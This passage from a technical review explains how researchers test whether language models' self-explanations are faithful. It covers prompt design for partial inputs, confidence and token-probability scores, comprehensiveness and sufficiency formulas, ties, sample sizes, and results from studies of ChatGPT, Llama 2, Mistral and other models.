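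An answer that fits the schema may still have little basis in the input. OpenAI warns that a model's attempt to follow the schema "can result in hallucinations" when the input is unrelated to it, and suggests telling the model what to return in such cases. A field can also allow an empty value, which would give the test an "unknown" option.

Researchers who can see the model's token probabilities do not need it to commit itself in writing. They can compare the probabilities of the two labels at the point where the answer should begin:

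$$f(x) = \frac{p(\text{positive})}{p(\text{positive}) + p(\text{negative})}$$

Suppose the probabilities for a partial review are 0.07 for "positive", 0.03 for "negative" and 0.90 for "unknown". The formula gives 0.7, and constrained decoding that always takes the most likely permitted token would return "positive". But the two labels have a combined probability of only 0.10, so the model was nine times as likely to answer "unknown" as to give either label. Reporting this combined probability alongside $f(x)$ gives both the best guess and a measure of how much it was forced.

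Open models supply these probabilities, but access through commercial interfaces has become inconsistent. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned token probabilities only with reasoning switched off. If that rule still applies, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol cannot return them, because their reasoning cannot be switched off. OpenAI does offer that setting for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. In the Google developer forum post *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a user reports that these models returned no probabilities, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash did. In 2025, Anthropic stated that its interface for calling Claude from programs written for OpenAI's models ignored requests for token probabilities.

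Reasoning also changes what the probabilities mean. If a model's reasoning has already reached "positive", the label token that follows will have a probability close to 1, even if the evidence was finely balanced. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, reasoning is on by default for Claude 5 models, and the compatibility interface does not return it. A one-word answer may therefore follow long reasoning that the experimenter never sees.

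The last method is to let the model abstain and then ask again in the same conversation, for example with "If you had to choose, which would it be?" This records both the abstention and the guess. But the earlier answer of "unknown" may affect the model's guess or its confidence, and only some of the texts receive the extra question.

| Method | What it needs in 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
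| Best-guess instruction | Any chat interface | The model may disregard it |
| List of two labels | Any chat interface | The model may disregard it |
| Output schema | An interface with constrained decoding, such as OpenAI's or Anthropic's | Forces a label even without evidence |
| Label probabilities | An open model, or a commercial one that returns them | Often unavailable; hard to interpret after reasoning |
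| Follow-up question | A chat interface that keeps the conversation | The abstention may influence the guess |

### The same prompt for every text

The best-guess instruction should be in the prompt for full inputs as well as partial ones, even though the model needs it only for the partial ones. Huang and colleagues consider a model with a different prompt to be in effect a different model, so changing the prompt between inputs would spoil the comparison.

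Write $f_s(x)$ for the prediction on text $x$ under prompt $s$, and let $s'$ be the same prompt with the best-guess instruction added. If the experimenter uses $s$ for the full text and $s'$ for the partial one, the measured change is

$$f_s(x) - f_{s'}(x_{-w}) = \left[f_s(x) - f_{s'}(x)\right] + \left[f_{s'}(x) - f_{s'}(x_{-w})\right].$$

A word-removal test should use the same prompt for the full and shortened texts. If only the shortened text comes with the instruction to make a best guess, the change in the prediction combines the effect of the instruction with the effect of removing the word. Huang and colleagues illustrate this requirement with "I really like this movie" and "I really this movie". Suppose the prediction for the full sentence is 0.95 without the instruction and 0.90 with it, and the prediction for the shortened sentence is 0.85 with it. Comparing 0.95 with 0.85 shows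 a fall of 0.10, but half of that comes from the instruction.

Occlusion and LIME, the methods researchers compare with self-explanations, must also query the model under the prompt that produced the self-explanation, or they explain a different model. Huang and colleagues therefore ran both methods separately for explain-then-predict and predict-then-explain. They could not reuse even the full-text predictions from one order in the other, and they had to run the slow LIME calculations twice.

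Output schemas can break the requirement without any visible change to the prompt. When a schema is used, Anthropic automatically adds a system prompt that describes the expected format, so a researcher who applies a schema only to partial inputs also changes the prompt. Adding "unknown" to the permitted labels may change it too. It is safest to use one schema for all texts in a test and to treat a run with different labels as a separate test. For the same reason, a researcher who uses a follow-up question should ask it after every text, including those the model labeled immediately.

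### Abstentions that look like labels

Instructing the model to give its best guess does not provide it with more evidence. When the input contains no evidence, a model that would otherwise have abstained can instead report middling confidence or give a default label.

Huang and colleagues removed words from a favourable review. Once only "of the, movies" was left, ChatGPT's prediction stayed at 0.50 as they removed the rest, down to a single comma. A comma has no sentiment, so 0.50 here in effect means "unknown", an answer the required format did not permit. But ChatGPT also gave 0.50 to a complete sentence that most people would call negative, "These are names to remember, in order to avoid them in the future". The number alone therefore does not show whether the evidence is absent, conflicting or just difficult to interpret.

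A score based on decision flips makes the problem worse, because it has to count 0.5 as either positive or negative. By Huang and colleagues' printed definition, a prediction is positive only if it is greater than 0.5. A positive review that falls from 0.9 to 0.5 has therefore flipped, while a negative review that rises from 0.1 to 0.5 has not. The model loses the same amount of confidence in both cases, but the explanation passes only in the first.

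A default label has a similar effect and is harder to notice. A model might answer "negative" whenever it finds no evidence of sentiment. If its explanations always named all the evidence, removing the named words from 50 positive and 50 negative reviews would change the model's answer on every positive review and on no negative one. The overall flip rate would be 50%, even though the explanations are equally good for both labels. A model that defaulted to "positive" would have the same overall rate, but only the negative reviews would flip. Reporting flip rates separately for positive and negative reviews reveals this pattern, which the overall rate hides.

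### Checks for a default answer

The most direct way to find a model's default answer is to send the usual prompt with an empty review and record the label and confidence. If the model returns "negative, 0.5", that is its default, and the experimenter can then look for suspicious clusters of the same answer among the partial inputs. Because an empty field is itself an unusual input, it is sensible to also test a few fragments that express no opinion, such as a lone comma, "of the" and "A film with acting". If they all produce the same answer, the default is probably stable.

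Swapping the labels tests whether a guess depends on the prompt's format. Huang and colleagues always mention positive first and code it as 1. Other versions could mention negative first or code negative as 1. If the model labels a partial review "positive" under one order and "negative" under the other, the remaining words did not determine the label. Şenol took a similar precaution with multiple-choice questions, distributing the correct answers almost evenly among the option positions so that always choosing the same letter would give a model no advantage. In a word-removal test, the full reviews need the same swaps so that their prompts match those for the partial reviews.

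Repeated runs show whether a forced answer is stable. Huang and colleagues used a temperature of zero, which makes the model choose its most likely token at every step, so repeating a query should have produced almost the same answer. Taubenfeld and colleagues instead used a temperature of 1, which lets the answers vary, and recorded the share of the usable replies that favoured each action. With 20 answers, a true share of 50% has a standard error of

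$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{20}} \approx 0.11,$$

so 20 runs can separate an even split from near-unanimity but not from 60%.

Agreement between runs does not prove that the model had evidence. On dilemmas that divided people evenly, a model's repeated answers still agreed on one action more than 91% of the time on average, even though many models had preferred to stay neutral on the same kinds of question. A default label would be just as consistent. Repeated runs can therefore expose an unstable guess, but ruling out a stable default requires the empty review and the swapped labels.

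### One partial review under both designs

As an example of a partial input, Huang and colleagues delete four words from "This is a really great movie with beautiful music and intricate plot", so the model sees "This a really movie with music and intricate". The table gives invented but plausible responses to two prompts that differ only in whether the model may answer "unknown".

| | Forced guess | "Unknown" allowed |
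|---|---|---|
| Full review | Positive, 0.9 | Positive |
| Partial review | Positive, 0.6 | Unknown |
| Change | Confidence falls by 0.3; the label stays the same | The model no longer gives a label |
| Result for the explanation | Some credit for the fall, none for a decision flip | Counts as faithful |

The forced guess shows which way the remaining words lean and how far the removal has moved the model's judgement. "Really" and "intricate" still suggest praise, so a weak positive is reasonable. When "unknown" is allowed, the test shows whether the model treats the remaining words as enough for a label, and a hint of praise may not be enough. Both responses can be correct for the same eight words, so a model that gives both has not contradicted itself.

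## Turning answers into faithfulness scores

A word-removal test produces the model's answer to the full review and its answers to one or more partial inputs. To compare explanations, researchers turn each answer into a number, $f$, and combine the numbers into a score. Choices at both steps can change which explanation scores best.

### Stated confidence and token probability

The number $f(x)$ can be the model's stated confidence, as in Huang and colleagues' experiments, or the probability of the label token. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), the two are not interchangeable, and evaluators should state which one they are testing.

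Researchers usually judge such numbers by their calibration, which is how well they match the model's accuracy. If a model gives 0.8 as its confidence in many answers, 80% of those answers should be correct. The standard measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which groups answers into bins by confidence and averages the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\right|$$

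Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, out of $n$ in total.

Neither stated confidence nor token probability is better calibrated everywhere. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) compares them for seven models on AfriMMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions. In African languages, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probability, but in English the two were about equal. Asking for a confidence figure can also change the answer. In the African languages, the two prompts led to the same option on only 73% of questions. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites earlier studies with opposite conclusions and finds that which measure is better calibrated can depend on how researchers measure calibration, even when the answers are the same.

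A word-removal test needs a confidence score that changes when evidence is removed, which is not quite the same as good calibration. Suppose a model's stated confidence is always 0.2 too high, so it writes 0.95 instead of 0.75 for the full review and 0.75 instead of 0.55 for the partial one. The model is badly calibrated, but the drop of 0.20 is accurate. Another model might write 0.95 for every text and label 95% of full reviews correctly. It is perfectly calibrated on those reviews, but its confidence stays the same when a word is removed.

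Stated confidence looks weaker by that standard. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, it ranked answers less well than token probability did in both English and the African languages. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

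*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a possible reason. The models' internal activity contained a well-calibrated signal of accuracy, but its direction was almost unrelated to that of their stated confidence, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 (1 would mean the same direction). Removing a word might therefore weaken the internal signal without changing the stated confidence, although this is an inference from the geometry, not a removal-test result.

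Madsen and colleagues reject ChatGPT's confidence figures as uncalibrated. Huang and colleagues found that the figures were round and often stayed the same when words were removed, which is a more serious problem for scoring faithfulness. They did not measure calibration.

Token probabilities make it possible to recover a finer number from a rounded one. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), the model's confidence begins with "0.", and the researchers weight each possible next digit $d$ by its probability $P(d)$:

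$$c = \sum_{d=0}^{9} P(d)\left(\frac{d}{10} + 0.05\right)$$

Each digit stands for the midpoint of its range, so 8 counts as 0.85. Suppose that the next digit is 8 with probability 0.55 and 9 with probability 0.45 on the full review, and that after a removal it is 8 with probability 0.9 and 7 with probability 0.1. A model that always writes the most likely digit gives 0.8 both times, but $c$ falls from 0.895 to 0.84.

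Researchers who use token probabilities still have to choose a scale. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) used a gradient-based method to score the prompt tokens of 120 questions for an open model. Nguyen explained the same output token three times, using its probability, the logarithm of its probability and its logit (the raw score from which the model computes the probability). The three rankings of the prompt tokens correlated with each other at only 0.47 to 0.62.

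This choice affects word removal less. Within one review, the deletion that lowers a probability most also lowers its logarithm most, but averages over several reviews can still change. Falls from 0.99 to 0.90 and from 0.60 to 0.51 are both 0.09 in probability, but they are 2.40 and 0.37 in log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Averaging changes in log-odds therefore gives much more weight to reviews on which the model was nearly certain before deletion.

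### Confidence in which label

In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the answer (0, 0.7) means "negative, 70% sure". Their formulas need a single number, though, and the formula for a decision flip treats any $f$ above 0.5 as positive. Used directly, 0.7 would turn this negative answer into a positive one. The obvious conversion for a stated confidence $c$ is

$$f = \begin{cases} c & \text{if the label is 1} \\ 1 - c & \text{if the label is 0} \end{cases}$$

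which gives 0.3. Huang and colleagues do not state whether they did this, and their printed predictions do not settle it. A review that begins "A hideous, confusing spectacle" has a prediction of 0.00, which makes sense as a probability of positive sentiment. Another, which complains that a story "flattens instead of sharpens", has 0.70, which looks like unconverted confidence in a negative label. ChatGPT may also have mislabelled the second review or misused the confidence scale.

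Released code could answer the question, but Huang and colleagues list none on their web pages for the paper. They followed the definitions and implementation in Zhou and Shah's *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022). That paper covers models that return a probability for each label, so it has no rule for converting ChatGPT's written answers.

The choice can change the result completely. Suppose a removal changes the answer to a negative review from (0, 0.7) to (1, 0.6).

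| Number used as $f$ | Before | After | Fall | Flip at the 0.5 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence as written | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 | No |
| Probability of "positive" | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.3 | Yes |
| Probability of the original label | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 | Yes |

The last row's score correctly credits the explanation, because the probability of the model's original label fell. DeYoung and colleagues define their score this way, using the probability of the label that the model predicted from the full text. A test that always uses the probability of "positive" must reverse the sign for negative reviews, or their results will cancel those of positive reviews.

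### Five scores for ranked words

Huang and colleagues used five scores, which Zhou and Shah define for an explanation that ranks all the words. In the table, $L$ is the number of words, $x_{-l}$ is the text without its $l$ highest-ranked words, $x_l$ contains only those words, and $g$ is the predicted label.

| Score | Definition | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | $\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{l=0}^{L}\left[f(x)-f(x_{-l})\right]$ | Higher |
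| Sufficiency | $\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{l=0}^{L}\left[f(x)-f(x_{l})\right]$ | Lower |
| Flip after removing the top word | 1 if $g(x_{-1}) \neq g(x)$, otherwise 0 | Higher |
| Fraction of words removed before a flip | Smallest $l$ for which $g(x_{-l}) \neq g(x)$, divided by $L$; 1 if the label never flips | Lower |
| Deletion rank correlation | $\rho(\delta, e)$ | Higher |

Comprehensiveness is high if the prediction falls soon after removal begins. Sufficiency measures how far the prediction on the chosen words alone is from the original prediction, so its name is misleading: a low value is good. If a model gives 0.95 to "A great film with wonderful acting" and 0.93 to "great wonderful", the gap is 0.02, so those two words are nearly enough to produce the original prediction.

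In the last row, $e$ is the list of word scores in the explanation, and $\delta$ is the list of changes in the prediction when each word is removed on its own. Spearman's rank correlation, $\rho$, compares how the two lists rank the words. It is 1 if the rankings match, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

All five scores depend only on how an explanation ranks the words. An explanation that gives "superb" 0.9 and "plot" 0.1 gets the same scores as one that gives them 0.75 and 0.5. The scores therefore don't test the size of a self-explanation's numbers, which a reader might take seriously.

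Occlusion has a built-in advantage on two of the scores. It ranks words by the effect of deleting each one, and the rank correlation measures agreement with that same order, so occlusion always scores the maximum of 1, as Zhou and Shah prove. No other explanation can flip more predictions by removing its top word, either. A self-explanation may therefore score lower than occlusion on these two measures only because it defines importance in some other way.

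### A worked example

For example, Huang and colleagues shortened the sentence "One of the greatest family-oriented, fantasy-adventure movies ever" word by word. ChatGPT's answer for the full sentence was 0.90.

| Removal | What disappears | Prediction | Fall from 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "ever" | 0.90 | 0 |
| 2 | "greatest" | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 3 | "family-oriented" | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 4 | "fantasy-adventure" | 0.80 | 0.10 |
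| 5 | "One" | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 6 to 9 | The full stop, "movies", "of", "the" | 0.50 each time | 0.40 each time |

The nine predictions after the removals average 0.644, so comprehensiveness over these removals is 0.90 − 0.644 = 0.256.

An early fall raises the average more than a later fall of the same size because it carries over to every later step. The fall of 0.10 after the removal of "greatest" counts in eight of the nine steps and contributes 0.10 × 8/9 = 0.089. The fall of 0.30 at removal 5 counts in five steps and contributes 0.30 × 5/9 = 0.167. If the prediction had dropped to 0.50 at the first removal and stayed there, the score would have been 0.40.

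Researchers use the word "comprehensiveness" for several different calculations, which give different results on this one sentence.

| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Remove the top word | 0 |
| Remove the top two words | 0.10 |
| Average over removing 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the text, the shares that Hase and colleagues use | 0.125 |
| Average over all 11 texts from the full sentence to the empty one, as Zhou and Shah define it | 0.245 |
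| Average over the nine printed removals | 0.256 |
| Remove the top five words | 0.40 |

The fourth result assumes a prediction of 0.50 on the empty text, which the printed sequence does not include. All six calculations use the same explanation and model. If one study reports a comprehensiveness of 0.25 and another reports 0.10, the scores may therefore differ only because the studies calculated them differently.

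Removing "ever" does not change the label, so the flip score for the top word is 0. The fraction of words removed before a flip depends on how the experimenter classifies a value of 0.50. If only values above 0.5 are positive, the label flips at the fifth of ten removals, so the fraction is 0.5. If 0.50 still counts as positive, the label never flips and the fraction is 1, the worst possible score.

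The model's starting confidence also limits the comprehensiveness score. If confidence returns to 0.50 when the model lacks evidence, it can fall by 0.40 for a review that started at 0.90, but by only 0.10 for one that started at 0.60. Explanations of confident predictions will therefore tend to score higher, even if they are no more faithful.

### Unranked lists and answers without numbers

A top-*k* list does not rank its words or those it leaves out, so there is no order in which to remove them one by one. Huang and colleagues therefore removed or kept all $k$ words at once:

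$$\text{comp@}k = f(x) - f(x_{-k}), \qquad \text{suff@}k = f(x) - f(x_k)$$

A third score is 1 if removing all $k$ words flips the label and 0 otherwise. The first formula is close to the original definition of comprehensiveness by DeYoung and colleagues, who remove the marked passage in one step. Experimenters can also use these scores to make comparisons with ranked explanations by taking the $k$ highest-scoring words from any ranking.

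If the model answers only with labels, there is no $f$ to subtract, so the score is the share of explanations that pass a yes-or-no test. Madsen and colleagues agree that faithfulness is a matter of degree. They argue that discrete answers can't measure that degree for a single review, but that the average across reviews shows how faithful the model's explanations are as a whole.

*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* provides evidence that labels alone can be enough for such averages. Its tests insert a random word into a text and check whether the explanation mentions that word when the insertion affects the prediction. An older score correlates these mentions with the change in the model's probabilities, while a simpler one uses only whether the label flipped. Across many combinations of model, dataset and prompt, the simpler score explained 92% of the variance in the older one.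 However, the study used 20,000 insertions per dataset, and it tested inserting words rather than removing them. For a single review, a flip gives far less information than a change in probability.

### Rounded predictions and ties

Many occlusion values were exactly zero (82.6% of words when ChatGPT explained first, 54.5% when it predicted first), a sign of a problem that affects all five scores. Comprehensiveness is lower because removing the first few words often changes nothing, and sufficiency is higher (worse) because keeping only the first few words does not restore the original confidence.

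Ties distort the deletion rank correlation most. If 15 words in a sentence have an occlusion value of zero, nothing determines their order. Huang and colleagues broke such ties at random, and every method's average correlation was between −0.03 and 0.02, including that of occlusion, which should have scored 1.

Huang and colleagues attribute this to the ties, but ties at zero can account for only part of it. Suppose $t$ of the $n$ words in a sentence tie, and a program breaks the ties at random once for the explanation and again for the measured changes. If the two lists are otherwise identical, the expected correlation is

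$$1 - \frac{t^3 - t}{n^3 - n}.$$

The sentences averaged about 18 words. At that length, the formula gives 0.42 with 15 ties, roughly the share in the explain-first condition, and 0.83 with 10 ties, roughly the share in the predict-first condition.

The correlation could fall further if the other words also tied. If every deletion in a sentence lowers the prediction by the same 0.1, the whole order is random and the expected correlation is zero. Such sentences may have been common enough to explain the result, or the calculation may have contained an error. The published averages are not enough to tell which.

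Researchers can avoid breaking ties at random by giving tied words the average of the ranks they share, as is usual for Spearman's correlation. Occlusion then scores 1 whenever at least two words differ in their effect. If all the words have the same effect, the correlation is undefined, and researchers can report how often that happens instead of including random scores in the average.

Ties between ChatGPT's own word scores are harder to handle, because cumulative removal requires an order. Averaging over many random orders reduces the noise from these ties but requires more queries. Another option is to remove tied words together.

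### The number of words removed

A longer list usually does better in a removal test, whether or not its words are well chosen. Imagine an 18-word review with two words of praise, either of which is enough for a positive label. The label changes only if the list contains both. A list of $m$ words chosen at random contains both with probability

$$\frac{m(m-1)}{18 \times 17}.$$

| Random words removed | Chance of removing both words of praise |
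|---|---|
| 3 | 2% |
| 9 | 24% |
| 15 | 69% |

A model that names 15 words at random would thus pass on more than two-thirds of such reviews without identifying anything.

*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* calls a score gameable to the extent that a model can do well on it even when its explanations are statistically unrelated to what affects its predictions. The study criticises the removal tests of Madsen and colleagues as gameable because the tests do not limit the number of words.

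Correlation-based scores can have the opposite bias. In the same study's insertion tests, short explanations from the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 scored higher than long ones. Few of the inserted words mattered (on one dataset, only 1.4% changed the prediction), so long explanations mostly added mentions of irrelevant words. The researchers therefore asked for explanations of several lengths and combined the results into one score. Researchers running a word-removal test could similarly ask models for one, three and five words and compare them at each length.

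Full rankings avoid the problem of list length, since the test eventually removes every word for every explanation, but they still need a random baseline. When Zhou and Shah tested RoBERTa on SST, a random order had a comprehensiveness of 0.218 and a sufficiency of 0.212.

The two values are close because both scores average predictions on random texts of the same lengths. Removing $l$ random words leaves $L - l$ random words, and keeping $l$ random words leaves $l$, so over all values of $l$ the two scores have equal expected values. Zhou and Shah also report comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, which has an expected value of zero for a random order. An explanation with a positive difference beats a random order on average, and one with a negative difference does worse.

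### Sample size and repeated runs

A flip rate or yes-or-no score $p$ measured on $n$ reviews has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. The margins below are for a rate of 50%, where the standard error is largest.

| Test set | Texts | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| SST sample of Huang and colleagues | 100 | ±9.8 points |
| Smallest dataset of Madsen and colleagues, an inference task | 277 | ±5.9 points |
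| IMDB test set of Madsen and colleagues | 25,000 | ±0.6 points |

The margins of error for Madsen and colleagues are somewhat too small, because they discarded texts that the model misclassified. With 100 sentences, a flip rate of 15% has a margin of about 7 points, so a gap of a few points between two explanations could easily be due to chance. Comparing the explanations sentence by sentence is more precise than comparing their totals, because it removes the effect of differences in difficulty between sentences.

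The number of queries does not show how precise a score is. Removing every word in turn from 100 sentences produces over 1,800 predictions, but all the predictions for a given sentence depend on the same text and initial answer. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* handles similar dependence by bootstrapping on the original examples. The procedure draws a new sample of examples with replacement, keeps all the results for each example together, recomputes the score, and repeats the process many times. The spread of the recomputed scores gives the margin of error.

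Repeating the test on the same reviews addresses a different uncertainty, which is that the model might have answered or explained itself differently. Let $\sigma_b$ be the standard deviation of the true scores between reviews, $\sigma_r$ the standard deviation between runs on one review, and $m$ the number of runs. The standard error of the average is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_r^2/m}{n}}.$$

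With invented values of 0.20 for $\sigma_b$ and 0.10 for $\sigma_r$, one run on each of 100 reviews gives a standard error of 0.022. Ten runs on each review reduce it only to 0.020, while one run on each of 200 reviews reduces it to 0.016. For a precise average, new reviews are usually a better use of queries than repeated runs.

The answer for the full review is an exception, because $f(x)$ appears in every difference. If ChatGPT had given 0.80 instead of 0.90 for the full sentence in the worked example, the average over the nine removals would have fallen from 0.256 to 0.156, even with the same answers for the partial inputs. Asking for the full-text prediction several times and averaging the answers takes only a few extra queries and reduces the effect of any one unusual answer on the score.

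Both main studies relied on single runs, with settings that allowed little variation. These settings make a result easier to reproduce, but they do not show whether another equally likely explanation would have passed. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that when an explanation fails the test, a different prompt or sample might still have produced a faithful one. They found that varying the prompts made little difference to the largest Llama 2's scores, but they tested the other models only with the default prompts.

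Repeating a test later can also mean testing a different model if its developer has updated it. Madsen and colleagues left out ChatGPT and GPT-4 partly because OpenAI updated them frequently and outside researchers could not choose a fixed version. They released their code and used models with downloadable weights, so other researchers can rerun the same test on the same models.

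## What the tests have found

Researchers using removal tests have reached conflicting conclusions about self-explanations, and their studies differ in almost every choice that affects a score. Huang and colleagues found self-explanations about as faithful as occlusion and LIME, while Madsen and colleagues concluded that people should not trust them in general. Brandl and Eberle found that models named influential words better than a technical attribution method did. *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues, 2024) found the reverse on other tasks.

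| Study | Models | Texts | Removal | Permitted answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | ChatGPT | 100 SST sentences | Deletion | Positive or negative, with a confidence | Fall in stated confidence; flips |
| Madsen and colleagues | Llama 2, Falcon, Mistral | IMDB reviews and three other tasks | Redaction marker | Positive, negative, neutral or unknown (on IMDB) | Share of texts the model can no longer classify |
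| Fayyaz and colleagues | Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral | Inference, fact-checking, biographies | Masking | The labels of each task | Flips |
| Brandl and Eberle | Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen3, Mistral | SST sentences, news articles | Masking | Positive or negative (on SST) | Fall in the probability gap between two answers |
| Doi and colleagues | Tulu-2 | Tweets and two other tasks | Redaction marker | Positive or negative (on tweets) | Flips |

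Explanations can reasonably be compared within one study, but comparisons of scores between studies mean little. For example, ChatGPT's self-explanations had a comprehensiveness of 0.19 under one prompt, while Zhou and Shah's random order of words scored 0.218 on RoBERTa. This doesn't show that ChatGPT's explanations are worse than random, because RoBERTa's probabilities change much more readily than ChatGPT's rounded confidence when words are removed.

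### ChatGPT against occlusion and LIME

Huang and colleagues obtained the following averages. The table omits the rank correlations, which were close to zero for every method.

| Order and explanation | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Flips after removing the top word (higher is better) | Fraction removed before a flip (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
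| Explain first, occlusion | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| Explain first, LIME | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| Explain first, self-explanation | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Predict first, occlusion | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| Predict first, LIME | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| Predict first, self-explanation | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.56 |

No method scored best on every measure. Self-explanations had the highest comprehensiveness when ChatGPT explained first and tied with LIME when ChatGPT predicted first, but LIME was slightly better on sufficiency in both cases. Most of the gaps are small for a sample of 100 sentences. For instance, the flip rates of 0.16 and 0.18 differ by two sentences.

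In Huang and colleagues' tests, removing LIME's top *k* words, about three in a typical sentence, lowered the prediction by 0.17 when ChatGPT explained first and by 0.18 when it predicted first. Removing ChatGPT's own top *k* words lowered it by only 0.10 and 0.11. These short-list results are less favourable to the paper's suggestion that self-explanations could substitute for LIME with less computation. ChatGPT's lists did better when the experimenters kept only the listed words, with the best sufficiency in both conditions (0.27 and 0.25).

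### Similar scores for different words

Huang and colleagues also found high disagreement between every pair of methods over which words mattered. This surprised them because the explanations for ChatGPT still scored about the same on faithfulness. In earlier work on conventional classifiers, explanations that disagreed also tended to differ in faithfulness.

The three methods may have scored similarly because the scores can't reliably distinguish good explanations from bad ones, since ChatGPT's confidence so often stays the same when a word is removed. Or all three methods may be equally mediocre, and a much better explanation may exist that none of them found.

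Two further experiments would help to decide whether the scores are weak measures or the explanations are mediocre. One is to score a deliberately bad explanation, such as one that ranks words in random or reversed order, which should do nearly as well as the real explanations if the scores are weak. The other is to search directly through many removal orders, which should turn up one that scores far higher if the explanations are mediocre. Huang and colleagues ran neither experiment, but comprehensiveness minus sufficiency should be about zero for a random order, so that difference allows a rough check against chance.

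| Explanation | Explain first | Predict first |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | −0.11 | −0.03 |
| LIME | −0.05 | 0.07 |
| Self-explanation | −0.06 | 0.05 |

In the explain-first condition, all three methods fall below the value for a random order. It would be odd for LIME to do worse than chance, since it fits its scores to the model's own responses. Sampling error and the uncertain treatment of negative reviews may partly explain the result. A fault in the test's scoring is at least as likely as a fault in three unrelated methods, which favours the view that the test's scores are weak. Either way, two explanations that name different words are not interchangeable just because their averages match.

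### Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral on film reviews

Madsen and colleagues tested three kinds of explanation: word lists, redacted copies, and counterfactuals, in which the model edits the text so that its own label should reverse. They published the scores as charts, so the table gives their verdicts instead of percentages.

| Kind of self-explanation | IMDB film reviews | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
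| Counterfactual | Llama 2 and Mistral consistently faithful, Falcon poor | No model consistently faithful |
| List of important words | Mistral far ahead of every other model | Largest Llama 2 faithful on bAbI and the inference task |
| Redacted copy | Larger Falcon far ahead | Larger Falcon also ahead on MCTest, a set of reading-comprehension questions |

In sentiment classification, counterfactuals were the best kind of explanation for Llama 2, word lists for Mistral and redacted copies for the larger Falcon. Larger models did not always produce better explanations. Mistral has 7 billion parameters, a tenth as many as the largest Llama 2, yet its word lists did much better on film reviews. Madsen and colleagues conclude that a model's explanations may be faithful on one task but not on another.

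The verdicts in the table are harder to compare across kinds of explanation than they appear. A word list passes if the model stops giving a label, while a counterfactual passes if the model gives the opposite one. A model can write a counterfactual that passes without identifying what mattered to its original label. For the Ned Kelly review, for example, the prompt asked for as few edits as possible, but Llama 2 wrote an almost entirely new review that praised the film and called it "a must-see". It then labelled this text positive, so the explanation passed, as any enthusiastic review would have.

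When the request was worded differently, Llama 2 kept the structure of the review and changed "awful" to "fantastic" and "worst" to "best". That version also passed. Although Llama 2 also swapped America and Australia, this version makes it much easier to see which words might have determined the label, but a pass rate counts both versions equally.

Mistral's success with word lists is also hard to interpret, because the study did not test the removal of random words for comparison. Mistral may have been better at finding the important words, or it may have listed more words or answered "unknown" more readily.

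### Prompted words against gradients

To control the number of words, Fayyaz and colleagues asked the model for as many words from each text as human annotators had marked. They then masked those words and counted how often the predicted label flipped. They repeated the test with words chosen by attention weights and by gradient methods, including Input×Gradient, which combines each token's internal vector with the sensitivity of the output to small changes in it. They used three tasks, none of them sentiment classification: judging whether one sentence follows from another, checking a claim against evidence and inferring a medical occupation from a short biography.

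Fayyaz and colleagues found that, on the inference task, the original versions of Llama 2 and Mistral never changed their answer even when every word of the input was masked. Llama 2 answered "entailment" (meaning that the second sentence follows from the first) for more than 80% of the examples, regardless of their content. No explanation can do well on the test when the model's answer doesn't depend on the text. The researchers suspect that this problem explains why earlier studies found that faithfulness varied so much between models and tasks.

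They therefore fine-tuned the models on each task and repeated the test. The table shows the percentage of labels that flipped for the original models on the biographies, which they already classified well, and for the fine-tuned models on the inference task.

| Words masked | Mistral, biographies | Llama 2, biographies | Llama 3, biographies | Mistral, inference | Llama 2, inference | Llama 3, inference |
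|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named by the model | 19.3 | 20.6 | 36.9 | 16.3 | 33.0 | 22.3 |
| Attention | 24.8 | 25.2 | 21.6 | 43.7 | 31.3 | 29.7 |
| Input×Gradient | 28.4 | 37.4 | 28.8 | 41.3 | 46.0 | 46.0 |
| Marked by people | 44.0 | 50.5 | 40.5 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 51.0 |
| Random | 5.5 | 15.9 | 4.5 | 27.0 | 26.7 | 28.3 |
| All | 100 | 71.0 | 67.6 | 68.7 | 57.3 | 81.3 |

After fine-tuning, the best gradient method did better than the model's own choice of words in every combination of model and task. On the inference task, two of the three models did worse with the words they named than with random words. This may be partly because the models did not always follow the request. Fayyaz and colleagues note that the models sometimes named the wrong number of words or words that were not in the text, so the experimenters may have masked fewer named words than random ones.

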